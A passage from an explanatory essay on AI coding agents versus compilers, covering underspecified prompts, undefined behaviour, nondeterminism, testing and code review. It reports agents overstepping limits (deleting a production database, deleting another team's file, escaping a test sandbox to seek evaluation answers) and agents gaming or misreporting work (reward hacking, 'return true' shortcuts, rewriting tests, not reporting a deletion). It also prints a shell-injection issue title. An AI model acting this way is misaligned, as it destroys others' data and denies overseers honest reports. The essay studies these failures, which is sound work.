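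A test with a clean file won't reveal the differences between the three versions. They also share some behaviour that the user may not want. All three crash on an empty file because they divide by zero. They also accept a line that reads `nan`, which Python converts to a "not a number" value, and the average then becomes `nan` too. The request doesn't specify whether either of these counts as an error.

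### Guessing

A C programmer can in principle learn the standard's list of undefined behaviour and avoid it, but a prompt has no such list. No sanitizer could report that the program skipped an input line the user wanted it to reject, because the user never wrote down that requirement. The user could write down more, but a prompt that specified the output for every input would be as exact as a program, and perhaps as much work to write.

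Models also handle undefined cases differently from compilers, which exploit them to make code faster. A model fills a gap in the prompt with what its training makes likely, which is often what the user wanted. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They chose 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated only half of the requirements for its task. In 41.1% of cases, the model's answers still met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

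The models were good at guessing format requirements (70.7%), such as starting with a summary, but much worse at guessing conditional requirements (22.9%), which apply only in certain circumstances. Error handling is conditional almost by definition, so models may guess it less well than the overall figure suggests. However, none of the tasks involved writing code, and the three models are now old. The strongest guessed slightly more than average, at 44.7%. Stating every requirement didn't fully solve the problem either, because accuracy fell by as much as 19% as prompts included more requirements.

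A coding agent is an AI model that writes, runs and revises code over many steps from instructions in ordinary language. A wrong guess can do more harm when such an agent acts on it. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents routine jobs in running software systems, such as deleting old branches of a code repository. They based 69 jobs on real incidents, known vulnerabilities and the documented behaviour of tools, and worded each job in 32 ways. The versions of each job differed only in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared production system.

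The team tested five combinations of agent and model. Depending on the combination, the agent hit a wrong target or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Vague targets caused most of the wrong-target errors. The agents were barely more cautious when there were signs that a mistake would damage a production system. These percentages don't describe everyday use, because only one wording in 32 was fully explicit and the team had turned off the option to confirm each command.

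Similar accidents happen in practice, though. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which provides a system that car-rental businesses rely on. An agent working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, reportedly deleted the production database and its backups because nothing in the instruction confined it to staging. The request clearly didn't permit this, but much of what a prompt rules out is unwritten, so the agent has to infer that too.

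### Asking for clarification

Unlike a compiler, an agent can ask what a programmer meant. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much asking helps. It used 100 tasks based on jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a second model, which played the client and had all the requirements. A third model checked the client's answers before the agent received them. The agent then wrote the software without further help, and succeeded only if the software passed every acceptance test.

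| Model | Without asking | After asking | With all requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models they tested, passed 67% of the tasks after asking.

The scores without asking probably exaggerate the harm of guessing. The tests expect a fixed start procedure and fixed formats, so an agent that guessed these details wrongly would fail even if a real client would have accepted its program. The difference between the last two columns is more informative. Luna failed 26 more tasks in every hundred when it had to ask for the requirements than when it had them all from the start. Agents also misunderstood some answers. When Li and colleagues later questioned the models about requirements the client had fully explained, the models got between 2.8% and 6.4% of them wrong.

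Asking questions also helps agents repair existing software. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave agents underspecified versions of real bug reports and found that asking improved their results by up to 74% compared with not asking.

Real clients are harder to question than a model that knows every answer. In the original Upwork conversations, about 31% of the requirements missing from the first request came up only after the first quarter of the conversation. Some clients may not have known what they wanted until they saw part of the work, in which case more questions at the start would not have helped. People may also stop paying attention to an agent that asks too often. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may well be harmless, but approval at that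 rate is weak evidence that the agent's plan matches what the user wants.

### When the prompt is source code

A user could avoid the ambiguity of English by giving the model exact source code to translate. Trail of Bits tried this with a small C function:

```c
int increment(int n) {
    return n + 1;
}
```

Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 all produced the same Python function, which also returns `n + 1`. The two functions return the same result for every `int` except the largest, 2,147,483,647, for which the C function has undefined behaviour. The Python function returns 2,147,483,648, because Python's integers have no upper limit.

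Trail of Bits concludes that the meaning of the code has changed and that none of the models noticed. But whether the translation is wrong depends on what it should preserve:

- If it should preserve what the C standard requires, the translation is correct. The source permits every result on that input, including 2,147,483,648.
- If it should preserve what the compiled program did, the translation may be wrong. Where the compiler produced code that wraps round, the Python function should return −2,147,483,648, which takes something like `(n + 1 + 2**31) % 2**32 - 2**31`.
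- If it should preserve what the programmer intended, nobody can tell from the source. The programmer may have known that `n` never gets that large, or other code may rely on the wraparound.

The models made no error by the usual definition of semantic preservation. Trail of Bits is right about the more general problem that no translator can tell from this function alone what the programmer expected. Even exact source code doesn't specify what the program should do where its behaviour is undefined.

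The same question comes up when programmers translate old C programs into Rust to get rid of memory errors. In Rust, `n + 1` stops the program on overflow in a debug build and by default wraps round in a release build, while `n.wrapping_add(1)` wraps round in both. The C standard permits either translation. According to *LLM4C2Rust* (Bedell, Siavash and Moin, 2026), rule-based translators preserve the C program's behaviour well, but they also keep its low-level style and often produce Rust code without the usual safety checks. AI models write more natural and usually safer Rust, but without any guarantee that it behaves like the C program.

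Somebody therefore has to check the result, which also requires deciding what the translation should preserve. *C2RustXW* (2026), which describes an AI translation tool, takes the running C program as the reference and counts any different output as an error in the Rust program. This is practical, but on an input that triggers undefined behaviour, the Rust program would have to copy whatever one compiler happened to produce. *RustAssure* (2025) instead compares formulas for what the C and Rust functions return, which can cover many inputs at once. Its model produced Rust code that compiled for 89.8% of the functions in five C projects. The formulas were equivalent for 72% of those, or about 65% of all the functions.

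Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, use a definition close to the C standard's. They describe a program's behaviour as a set of traces, where a trace records the program's interactions with the outside world and its final result. A translation is correct if

$$\text{Beh}(\text{Rust program}) \subseteq \text{Beh}(\text{C program}).$$

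The Rust program may behave only in ways the C program permits, though it need not allow all of them. If an input triggers undefined behaviour in the C program, any behaviour is permitted, so the Rust program may do anything on that input.

In one study, GPT-6 Sol translated 519 C programs into Rust, and an AI agent then tried to prove each translation correct, with a proof checker verifying the result. This method, called translation validation, checks each translation separately and doesn't require trust in the translator. The agent proved 486 translations correct and found three that were wrong. Another 23 were flagged as wrong, but these were false alarms caused by undefined behaviour in the C source, 20 of them by signed overflow. The method compares the two programs after Clang and rustc have converted them to LLVM's internal form. By then, Clang may have given an overflow one definite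 result, so a Rust program that does something else looks wrong even though the C source permits that behaviour.

Three wrong translations in 519 is a good result, but the programs averaged only 13 lines, and the team decided by hand which inputs counted for each one. A C program also fixes the result on nearly every input, so it gives a model far more information than an ordinary request does.

### Determinism and faithfulness

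Trail of Bits regards determinism as the most important difference between compilers and AI models. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 159 studies, also contrasts deterministic compilers with models whose changes to code always need checking. But determinism is different from faithfulness, which means producing output that the input permits, and a tool can have either property without the other.

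| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Same output every time | A correct compiler with fixed settings | Ubuntu's gcc, which always compiled `1 > 255` to true |
| Output varies | A JavaScript engine that recompiles code while it runs | A model that misreads a request in a different way each time |

Under the same settings, gcc would remove the null check from the tun driver every time it compiled that source. The C standard allowed the removal, but the programmer didn't expect it, and the consistency made the kernel no safer. By contrast, according to a Mechanical Orchard post, JavaScript engines have long produced machine code that changes as a program runs. Programmers accept this because the program still does what its source code specifies.

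The code an AI model writes can also vary harmlessly from run to run. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, Jacopin (2026) gave models a prompt containing 28 tests and asked them to write a priority queue in Rust, a data structure that returns its smallest item first. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote six different versions in ten runs, and all of them passed the tests. Jacopin calls the differences purely cosmetic, although passing 28 tests doesn't prove that the versions behave alike on every input. Variation was more of a problem with Mistral Medium, which wrote 50 different programs in 50 runs, only 31 of which compiled. None of Claude 3 Haiku's programs compiled.

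Part of the variation is deliberate. A model writes text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer.

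In practice it often doesn't, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, traces this mainly to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order matters in floating-point arithmetic, where $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0 but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

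The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the same change raised the time to answer 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) likewise separates variation caused by sampling from variation caused by batching. Fixing the random numbers removes only the variation caused by sampling.

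Model updates also change the output, and they seem to do so most where the prompt leaves a requirement unstated. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models and found that accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones.

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can eliminate all three causes and make the model deterministic. Failures would then be easier to reproduce, but any misinterpretation of an ambiguous request would also recur every time.

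### Comparing several answers

If a model writes several programs for one prompt and they behave differently, the prompt is probably underspecified. Some tools run the programs on the same inputs, group the ones that behave alike, and ask the user for clarification if there is more than one group. This resembles differential testing of compilers, except that differences in behaviour suggest a problem with the prompt rather than with a compiler.

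Richter and Papadakis tested whether gaps in a prompt show up as disagreement between the generated programs. They used three sets of Python problems, along with versions that other researchers had deliberately made unclear, and usually asked each of three models for ten programs per problem. On the unclear versions of MBPP, a set of simple exercises, all ten programs behaved alike and were wrong in 23% to 55% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of gap. A tool that asks questions only when programs disagree would have asked none in these cases.

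One of the original MBPP exercises asks for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Given 3, 7.5 and a piece of text, the models' programs return 7.5, the largest number, but the exercise's tests expect 3, the largest integer. The models' answer is at least as sensible, and is wrong only in the sense that it differs from what the author intended. Other unanimous failures occurred because some problems, especially in the hardest set, were too difficult for these 2025 models, not because the prompts had gaps.

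Ten matching programs are weak evidence because, by the same calculation as for a tool's clean record, they are still compatible with a 26% chance that the next program will behave differently. Getting this below 1% takes about 300 programs per problem, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost over $391 for 378 small exercises. Even then, the agreement would show only that the model interprets the prompt consistently, and its interpretation might not be the user's.

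Asking a question when the programs disagreed raised GPT-4.1 mini's success rate on the ambiguous MBPP exercises from 36.4% to 51.3%, still well below the 75.8% it achieved on the original wording. The questions were based on differences between the model's programs, so if two programs shared a basic mistake and differed only in a detail, the question was about the detail. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, which makes the model's output more random, reduced the share of unanimous wrong answers on the original exercises from 15.1% to 10.3%. Making a model more deterministic may therefore make its misunderstandings harder to notice.

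## What passing tests shows about generated code

If a model misreads a request the same way every time, its programs will agree with each other, but someone who knows the right answer can still catch the mistake by running one of them. A test automates this by running the program on an input $x$ and checking that the output is in $S(x)$, the set of outputs the specification permits. Tests can also settle questions the prompt left open. For example, a test that requires an error message for the price "6O" rules out the version of `average` that skips the line.

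Some developers now rely on tests instead of reading the code. According to a guide to AI programming quoted in *Fragments* (2026), "verified" used to mean "read by you". The guide argues that tests, type checkers and other automatic checks now have to do most of the verification, and that people should read code only where their judgement matters. How well this works depends on where the tests' expected answers come from and whether the agent could see them while writing the code.

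### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM makes software that controls who can use a company's systems. In July 2025 three people there started a team that would write no code by hand. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) says the team's two rules forbid humans from writing code and from reviewing it.

The agents didn't get very far until the team added tests, and then they began to take shortcuts. McCarthy's example is `return true`, which can pass a narrow test without doing any of the work. Suppose an agent has to write a function that decides who may open a document:

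```python
def may_open(user, document):
    return True
```

This function lets a stranger open the budget, but it would still pass if the tests checked only that an employee can open the staff handbook and a manager can open the budget.

An agent could also rewrite a test to match faulty code if the test was stored alongside that code. The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often kept them where the coding agents couldn't see them. Machine-learning researchers hold back data for the same reason, to find out whether a model has learned more than its training examples. Much of StrongDM's software itself uses AI models, whose output varies, so the team replaced pass or fail with a score it calls satisfaction:

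$$\text{satisfaction} = \frac{\text{runs that probably satisfy the user}}{\text{all observed runs of all scenarios}}$$

An AI model can judge whether a run satisfies the user.

The software also has to work with other companies' services, so the team built working imitations of six of them, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs. Agents can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the imitations and test failures that would be dangerous on the real services. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) describes visiting the team in October 2025. As he understood it, agents built each imitation from the service's public documentation. Jay Taylor, who created the imitations, later explained that he also required them to work with popular client libraries, the ready-made code that other programs use to connect to each service. The libraries were a useful outside check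 because they already worked with the real service.

An imitation could pass that check and still differ from the original. For example, the real service might return a list of employees in pages of 100, while the imitation returns the whole list at once. A program that reads only the first page would pass every scenario against the imitation but miss every employee after the 100th in real use.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* criticises the method because the same kind of technology writes the code and judges it, so the writer and the judge may miss the same faults. Suppose 10 of 100 runs fail the user and the judge notices only five. Measured satisfaction is then 95%, although the true figure is 90%. If the agents repair those five, the score rises to 100% while the other five runs still fail. Hidden scenarios also become less hidden if the agents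 learn which ones failed and try again, so a team would need new scenarios from time to time.

McCarthy gives no satisfaction scores or count of faults that customers found, so the account is good evidence that a small team can build software this way but weak evidence that the software is reliable. Even a published score would be hard for a customer to use, because no industry standard defines how high it should be, as Stanford Law School points out. The method can also be expensive. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI usage. Willison calculates that this could add $20,000 a month, which would make the method far less interesting to him.

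### Martin's constraints

Robert C. Martin wrote *Clean Code*, a well-known book on making code easy to read. In April 2026 he argued that people should measure AI-written code instead of reviewing it line by line. Codeminer42's *Stop Reading AI Code. Start Measuring It. (A Rails Playbook.)* reproduces his post, in which he proposed measuring test coverage, the size and complexity of the code, and the dependencies between its parts. He also recommended mutation testing, which checks the tests themselves.

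In July Martin wrote that he read none of his agents' code, because that was the only way to benefit from their speed. Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes him comparing this with not reviewing "the binary generated by the compiler". He said he had learned to trust the output of a "properly constrained AI", within limits, so his comparison depends on the constraints. Seemann's *Releasing AI-generated software* (2026) quotes Martin's list of constraints, which includes unit tests for small pieces of code, tests in a plain-language format called Gherkin, and quality-assurance procedures.

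Mutation testing is the least familiar item on the list. Suppose an agent writes this function for an online shop:

```python
def free_delivery(total):
    return total > 50
```

One test checks that an order of 80 qualifies for free delivery, and another checks that an order of 20 does not. Together they run every line, so test coverage is 100%. A mutation tool then changes the condition for free delivery from over 50 (`>`) to at least 50 (`>=`) and runs the tests again. Both still pass, so the tool reports that neither test detects the change, and the agent adds a test for an order of exactly 50.

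The agent then has to decide what that test should expect. If the shop wanted orders of 50 to qualify, the function is wrong, and a test based on the shop's rule would reveal the mistake. But an agent that takes the answer from the existing code will write a test expecting no free delivery. The mutation score goes up, and the new test will fail if someone corrects the function. Mutation testing is good at finding code that the tests barely check, but it can't determine whether that code is right.

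Goldsmith (2026), in *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code*, describes the loop Martin was using in August. He ran the program, had agents diagnose and fix problems, had an agent audit the fixes, and had an agent repair whatever the audit found. Martin still read the audit, and he advised others to read it very carefully, especially the part about what the agent had not done. Agents completed small tasks ten to twenty times faster than he could, but his overall gain was about fivefold after all the checks. Six agents arranged like an assembly line worked well, whereas six working in parallel duplicated each other's code and produced "very bad results".

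By October, Seemann reported that Martin had "walked back on his harness use" (a harness is the tools and checks around an agent). Seemann doesn't describe the change, so it could mean fewer checks or just different ones. Other developers were arguing for fewer. Zmiev (2026) claims in *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory* that the newest models do better with a short, simple request than inside an elaborate harness. Zmiev cites a trial in which Dan Luu gave agents 26 different testing instructions while they implemented Zstd, a file-compression format. Agents with no extra instructions did well above average, and several popular sets of testing advice did worse. This is evidence against telling a capable agent how to test, but not against running independent tests on the finished program.

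### When the right answer is known

Tests are most informative when an oracle supplies the right answers. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project that had several oracles. In early 2026 Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 AI agents to write a C compiler in Rust. The agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, worked for two weeks without internet access and produced about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. He put most of his effort into the agents' working environment, including the tests. He reasoned that the agents would solve the wrong problem if the tests were not nearly perfect.

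Much of the testing used suites that people had written for other compilers, so the agents had not chosen the expected answers. The new compiler eventually passed 99% of most suites. Compiling the Linux kernel was harder to organise, because it was one enormous task instead of hundreds of separate ones. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini solved this by using gcc as the oracle:

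1. The test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with gcc and the rest with the new compiler.
2. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files that the new compiler had handled.
3. If the kernel failed, the test program recompiled some of those files with gcc and tried again, which narrowed down the suspects.

If one file among 1,024 is at fault, halving the set of possible files with each build finds it in ten builds. Each agent could now look for a different bug in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those pairs took another search.

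The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, as well as the Postgres database and the game Doom. But it needed gcc for one stage of booting Linux on x86 machines, because the code it generated for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32. Even with every optimisation on, it produced less efficient programs than gcc did with every optimisation off. New features and bug fixes often broke something that had worked.

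Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, called the project real progress, but found design choices that seemed meant to pass the tests rather than handle C programs in general. He concluded that the compiler would not do well far beyond its test suite, and thought its list of reported bugs supported this. Carlini similarly warned that people who see an unsupervised agent's tests pass may wrongly conclude that the work is finished.

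A 99% pass rate is also much less impressive for a compiler than for most programs. With optimisation off, gcc failed on only one of Regehr's first million random programs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because test suites deliberately include difficult cases, but a 99% pass rate isn't enough reason to stop checking a compiler's output. AI models have improved since February, so the project shows more about what tests can miss than about what agents can now build.

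Another advantage of an oracle like gcc is that it makes an unlimited supply of tests possible. Csmith can generate a new C program every few seconds, and gcc can supply the expected output, barring its own mistakes. An agent could tailor its code to a fixed list of tests, but not to programs generated after the code is written.

Reconstructing the source code of an old video game can provide an even stronger check. 404 Media and TechSpot reported in October 2026 that hobbyists were using AI for this work and comparing the results with the original game. If the reconstructed source, compiled with the original compiler and settings, produces exactly the same bytes as the original, the two programs will behave alike on every input, so nobody has to choose test inputs.

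Even this check covers only the compiled program. In C, `x + x` and `x << 1` can compile to the same machine instruction, so either would match the original game. But left-shifting a negative number is undefined behaviour, while adding two small negative numbers is not. A reconstruction that uses the shift could match every byte and still go wrong when somebody compiles it with a newer compiler. A matching reconstruction also keeps any bugs in the original, which somebody restoring an old game usually wants.

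Most new software has no earlier program to match. Somebody, or some agent, has to decide what each test should expect.

### Tests that repeat the mistake

Fowler (2026), in *Recent Changes*, calls automated testing "problematic" when AI agents write both the program and its tests. One misunderstanding can affect both. Suppose agents write 1,000 functions and misread the request for 100 of them. If someone who reads the requests independently writes the tests, and those tests catch 90% of the mistakes, ten faulty functions get through. If the agents write the tests instead and repeat their misreading in 60 of the 100 cases, those 60 functions pass. If the tests catch 90% of the other 40, four more get through, for a total of 64. Every function that gets through has passed all its tests, so the test report looks the same in both cases.

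Writing the tests before the code removes one source of shared mistakes. In *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*, Bouchery (2026) describes having an agent derive tests in ordinary language from a written specification before it writes any code. The agent can't take the expected answers from the code, as the agent testing free delivery might, because no code exists yet. It later turns the tests into a script that checks the application without using an AI model, so the model can't invent a passing result. Bouchery concedes, however, that the result is "only as good as the test".

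The agent may still misread the specification. If the specification calls for a discount "after ten orders", the agent could decide that the tenth order qualifies and write both the test and the code to match. But the plain-language test would state that a customer placing a tenth order gets the discount. The shop's manager could spot that mistake without being able to read code, so reading the tests may be a good use of the time saved by not reading the program.

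A reader is less likely to notice a missing test. Seemann considers missing tests the most common mistake in test-driven development, where programmers write each test before the code it checks. Each missing case leaves the program underspecified, possibly without anyone realising. Security flaws often go undetected this way because ordinary tests use the sort of input that ordinary users provide.

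Goldsmith describes an example from June 2026 at Snowflake, a data-storage company. One of its public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, ran a script whenever somebody reported a problem. A change to the script, with GitHub's AI tool Copilot Autofix listed as a co-author, removed a safeguard and left something like this:

```bash
echo "New issue: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}"
```

GitHub copies the title into the script before running it. For the title `Login fails`, the script prints "New issue: Login fails", and a test with a title like that passes. But somebody could submit the title `Crash"; date; echo "`. Its first quotation mark ends the text that `echo` prints, and the machine then runs `date` as a command. An attacker could have replaced `date` with a command that read the project's secrets. Five days after the change, an AI agent run by the security company Wiz exploited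 the flaw and obtained a token that gave it read access to some of Snowflake's internal projects. Snowflake fixed the script the same day and found no sign that any other outsider had gained access. Wiz could not tell whether Copilot had introduced the flaw or had only failed to notice it.

The missing case can also be a build instead of an input. An agent writing C might check for overflow like this:

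```c
int add_stock(int have, int delivered) {
    if (have + delivered < have) return -1;   // too large
    return have + delivered;
}
```

Suppose the test adds 1 to the largest `int` and expects −1. If the debug build keeps the check and the addition wraps around, the test passes. In the release build, the compiler may assume signed overflow never happens and reduce the condition to `delivered < 0`. The same call then returns a large negative number as the stock level. The function also mishandles returned goods, because a negative delivery triggers the check in either build.

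Agents probably pick up this kind of check from existing code, since STACK found unstable code in so many Debian packages. A team that doesn't read its agents' C code should therefore run its tests on the release build as well as with sanitizers.

### When agents cheat

Agents sometimes pass a test without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often this happens, with results for 20 models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model faced 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating could mean tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

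| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The scenarios cover more than programming tests. In one, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

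Each percentage is an average over the 25 scenarios, so two models with the same score could behave differently. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated in 4% of its runs in every scenario. The first would be safer for a team that could avoid that one situation. But Gemini 3.8 Flash's average is high enough that it must have cheated in at least 16 of the scenarios.

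Small rates of cheating add up over a long project. If an agent cheats independently on 0.8% of tasks, the chance of at least one cheat in 50 tasks is $1 - 0.992^{50}$, or about 33%. At 4.1%, it is about 88%. Everyday rates are probably lower, because Gray Swan looks for cheating and most ordinary tasks offer less opportunity for it. But a team that doesn't read the code may not notice the cheating.

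Whether an agent cheats on tests seems to depend as much on the circumstances as on the model. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, discusses a Harvard preprint in which 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Mawer planted an approved test hack in a code repository and ran Claude Code on it 200 times, and no run copied the hack. By the rule of three, the rate of copying in that setting is probably below 1.5%. Mawer concludes that cheating spreads more through a team's rules for accepting work than through the code. That is plausible, but testing one repository and one kind of hack can't establish it.

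None of the 200 runs removed the hack either. A team relying on the agents to clean up would have kept a test that proved nothing and continued to pass.

Researchers can make cheating easier to detect with a test that contradicts the request. Suppose the request is to sort numbers in ascending order, but the test expects the input 1, 2, 3 to return 3, 2, 1. No program can satisfy both, so the agent should report the conflict. If it passes the test without mentioning the conflict, it has ignored the request, though it may have honestly guessed that the request was out of date. The evidence of cheating is much clearer if the agent writes a program that sorts correctly except when the input is exactly 1, 2, 3.

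### Why an agent differs from an optimiser

An agent that writes code to fit its tests creates a problem similar to the one with debug and release builds. In both cases a program works under test and fails in use, because passing under one set of conditions doesn't guarantee working under another. But a compiler has no information about which inputs the tests will use. When it removes an overflow check from the release build, it does so for every input, so testing that build with more inputs may well expose the fault.

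An agent can often read the tests, and it can change the program in response. Adding more tests helps less if the agent can see those too, because it can write a special case for each one. Human programmers have done something similar. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test.

Agents may also look for the answers outside the test environment. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in search of the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

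The best remedy is to test the finished program on inputs that the agent has never seen. StrongDM attempts this with hidden scenarios. An oracle makes such testing easy because it can supply the expected output for any new input. The team also has to prevent the agent from accessing the tests and the scoring program.

### Outages linked to AI code

Faults do reach users. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a July and August 2026 survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies that develop critical software. Of these leaders, 81% said their organisation had suffered an incident or outage linked to its use of AI coding tools in the previous six months. They estimated that 35% of AI-written code reached users before engineers fully understood it.

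InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) notes that the research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools and benefits if companies worry about bugs. The respondents work on unusually complicated software, and they judged for themselves what had caused each incident.

Even if the 81% is accurate, it doesn't show that AI-written code fails often. Suppose each company released 10,000 AI-written changes in those six months, and each change had the same independent chance $p$ of causing an incident. The share of companies with at least one incident would be

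$$1 - (1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.81, \qquad p \approx \frac{1}{6{,}000}.$$

One bad change in 6,000 would be a good record for most software. But if each company had released only 100 changes, the same 81% would imply about one bad change in 61, which would be alarming. The survey would have needed data on how many changes each company released, and how often changes written by people caused incidents over the same period, to distinguish these cases.

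## What reading the code catches

StrongDM's team bans code review, and Martin chose to stop reading his agents' code. Both give up the chance to catch faults by reading. How much they lose depends on how many faults reviewers would find, and reviewers miss many.

### How many faults people find

Researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. In another experiment, many developers who had missed a flaw in how a program handled its input found it after the researchers warned them about it, but 60 participants still could not find it. Security flaws often have no effect on ordinary use, so reviewers may do better with other kinds of mistake.

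Careful reading is also slow. In *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument*, Depierre (2026) says effective review is limited to about an hour per session and 400 lines per hour, but doesn't name the studies behind these figures. At that pace, one person would need 250 hours to read the 100,000 lines of Carlini's C compiler. At two sessions a day, which Depierre guesses is the average, the review would take 125 working days, whereas 16 agents wrote the code in two weeks.

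Measuring whether people review AI-written code differently is hard because the code itself may differ. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using only human-written Python and labelling parts of it as AI-generated. The study tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as each reviewed four files of about 77 lines. The same passage was labelled for some participants and not for others. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% where the code was complex. But their eyes moved across it in jumps of about the same length, and closer reading normally produces shorter jumps. The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not count how many each person found, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time helped.

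Depierre mentions tentative evidence that people who review AI-written code find fewer defects and feel more confident, but again names no study. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a paper about AI-written contributions to software projects, lists reviewers' fatigue, excessive trust in automation and misplaced confidence among the topics that still need research.

The larger effect of AI may be that people read less of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026 the company was handling 3.1 times as many changes with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. For every 100 changes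 the company had handled before, it now handled 310, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the measure leaves out unnoticed faults and code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. The company was also unusually well prepared for AI, with no limit on what its developers could spend on it.

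### Approving code without understanding it

A programmer who changes an unfamiliar system by hand has to understand it first, or the change will probably fail. Diomidis Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, calls this a "built-in control gate". But someone reviewing an AI-written change that has already passed its automatic tests can approve it without understanding it, and without realising that they don't.

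Spinellis gives several reasons to expect this. People overestimate how well they can explain how things work, as psychologists found when they asked students about devices such as can openers and photocopiers. AI-written code tends to look right even when it is wrong. People also trust automated systems too readily, so they accept bad suggestions and overlook omissions such as a missing test. This evidence comes from psychology and other kinds of automation, and doesn't show how large the effect is in code review.

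Reviewers could always approve a human-written change they didn't understand, but its author usually had to understand it to write it. An AI-written change can be approved without anyone having understood it.

When Seemann heard that Martin no longer read his agents' code, he similarly wondered how anyone could know that it was correct. But he reminded himself that "looking at the code was never foolproof". Programmers misunderstand their own code, and code reviews miss bugs, even though research ranks reviews among the better ways of finding them. He concludes that an AI-driven process only has to be better than the human one and doesn't have to be perfect. People often propose the same standard for self-driving cars. He does not claim that AI has met it.

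Seemann's standard is sensible, but it applies to the whole process. Suppose people leave 20 faults in every 1,000 changes and their reviewers catch half, so 10 reach users. An AI model that leaves only 15 is a better programmer, but if nobody reads its code and everything else is equal, all 15 reach users. To apply the standard, a team needs to know how many faults reach users under each process, and few teams keep such figures.

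### The Vendetect case

Trail of Bits describes a faulty AI change that initially looked right even to the person who had written the original code. Vendetect, the company's tool for finding code copied from one repository to another, crashed for a developer who suspected that somebody had copied their work. The developer asked Claude for help. Claude blamed a recursive function, because deep recursion can crash a Python program. It rewrote the function without recursion and submitted the change with a detailed explanation.

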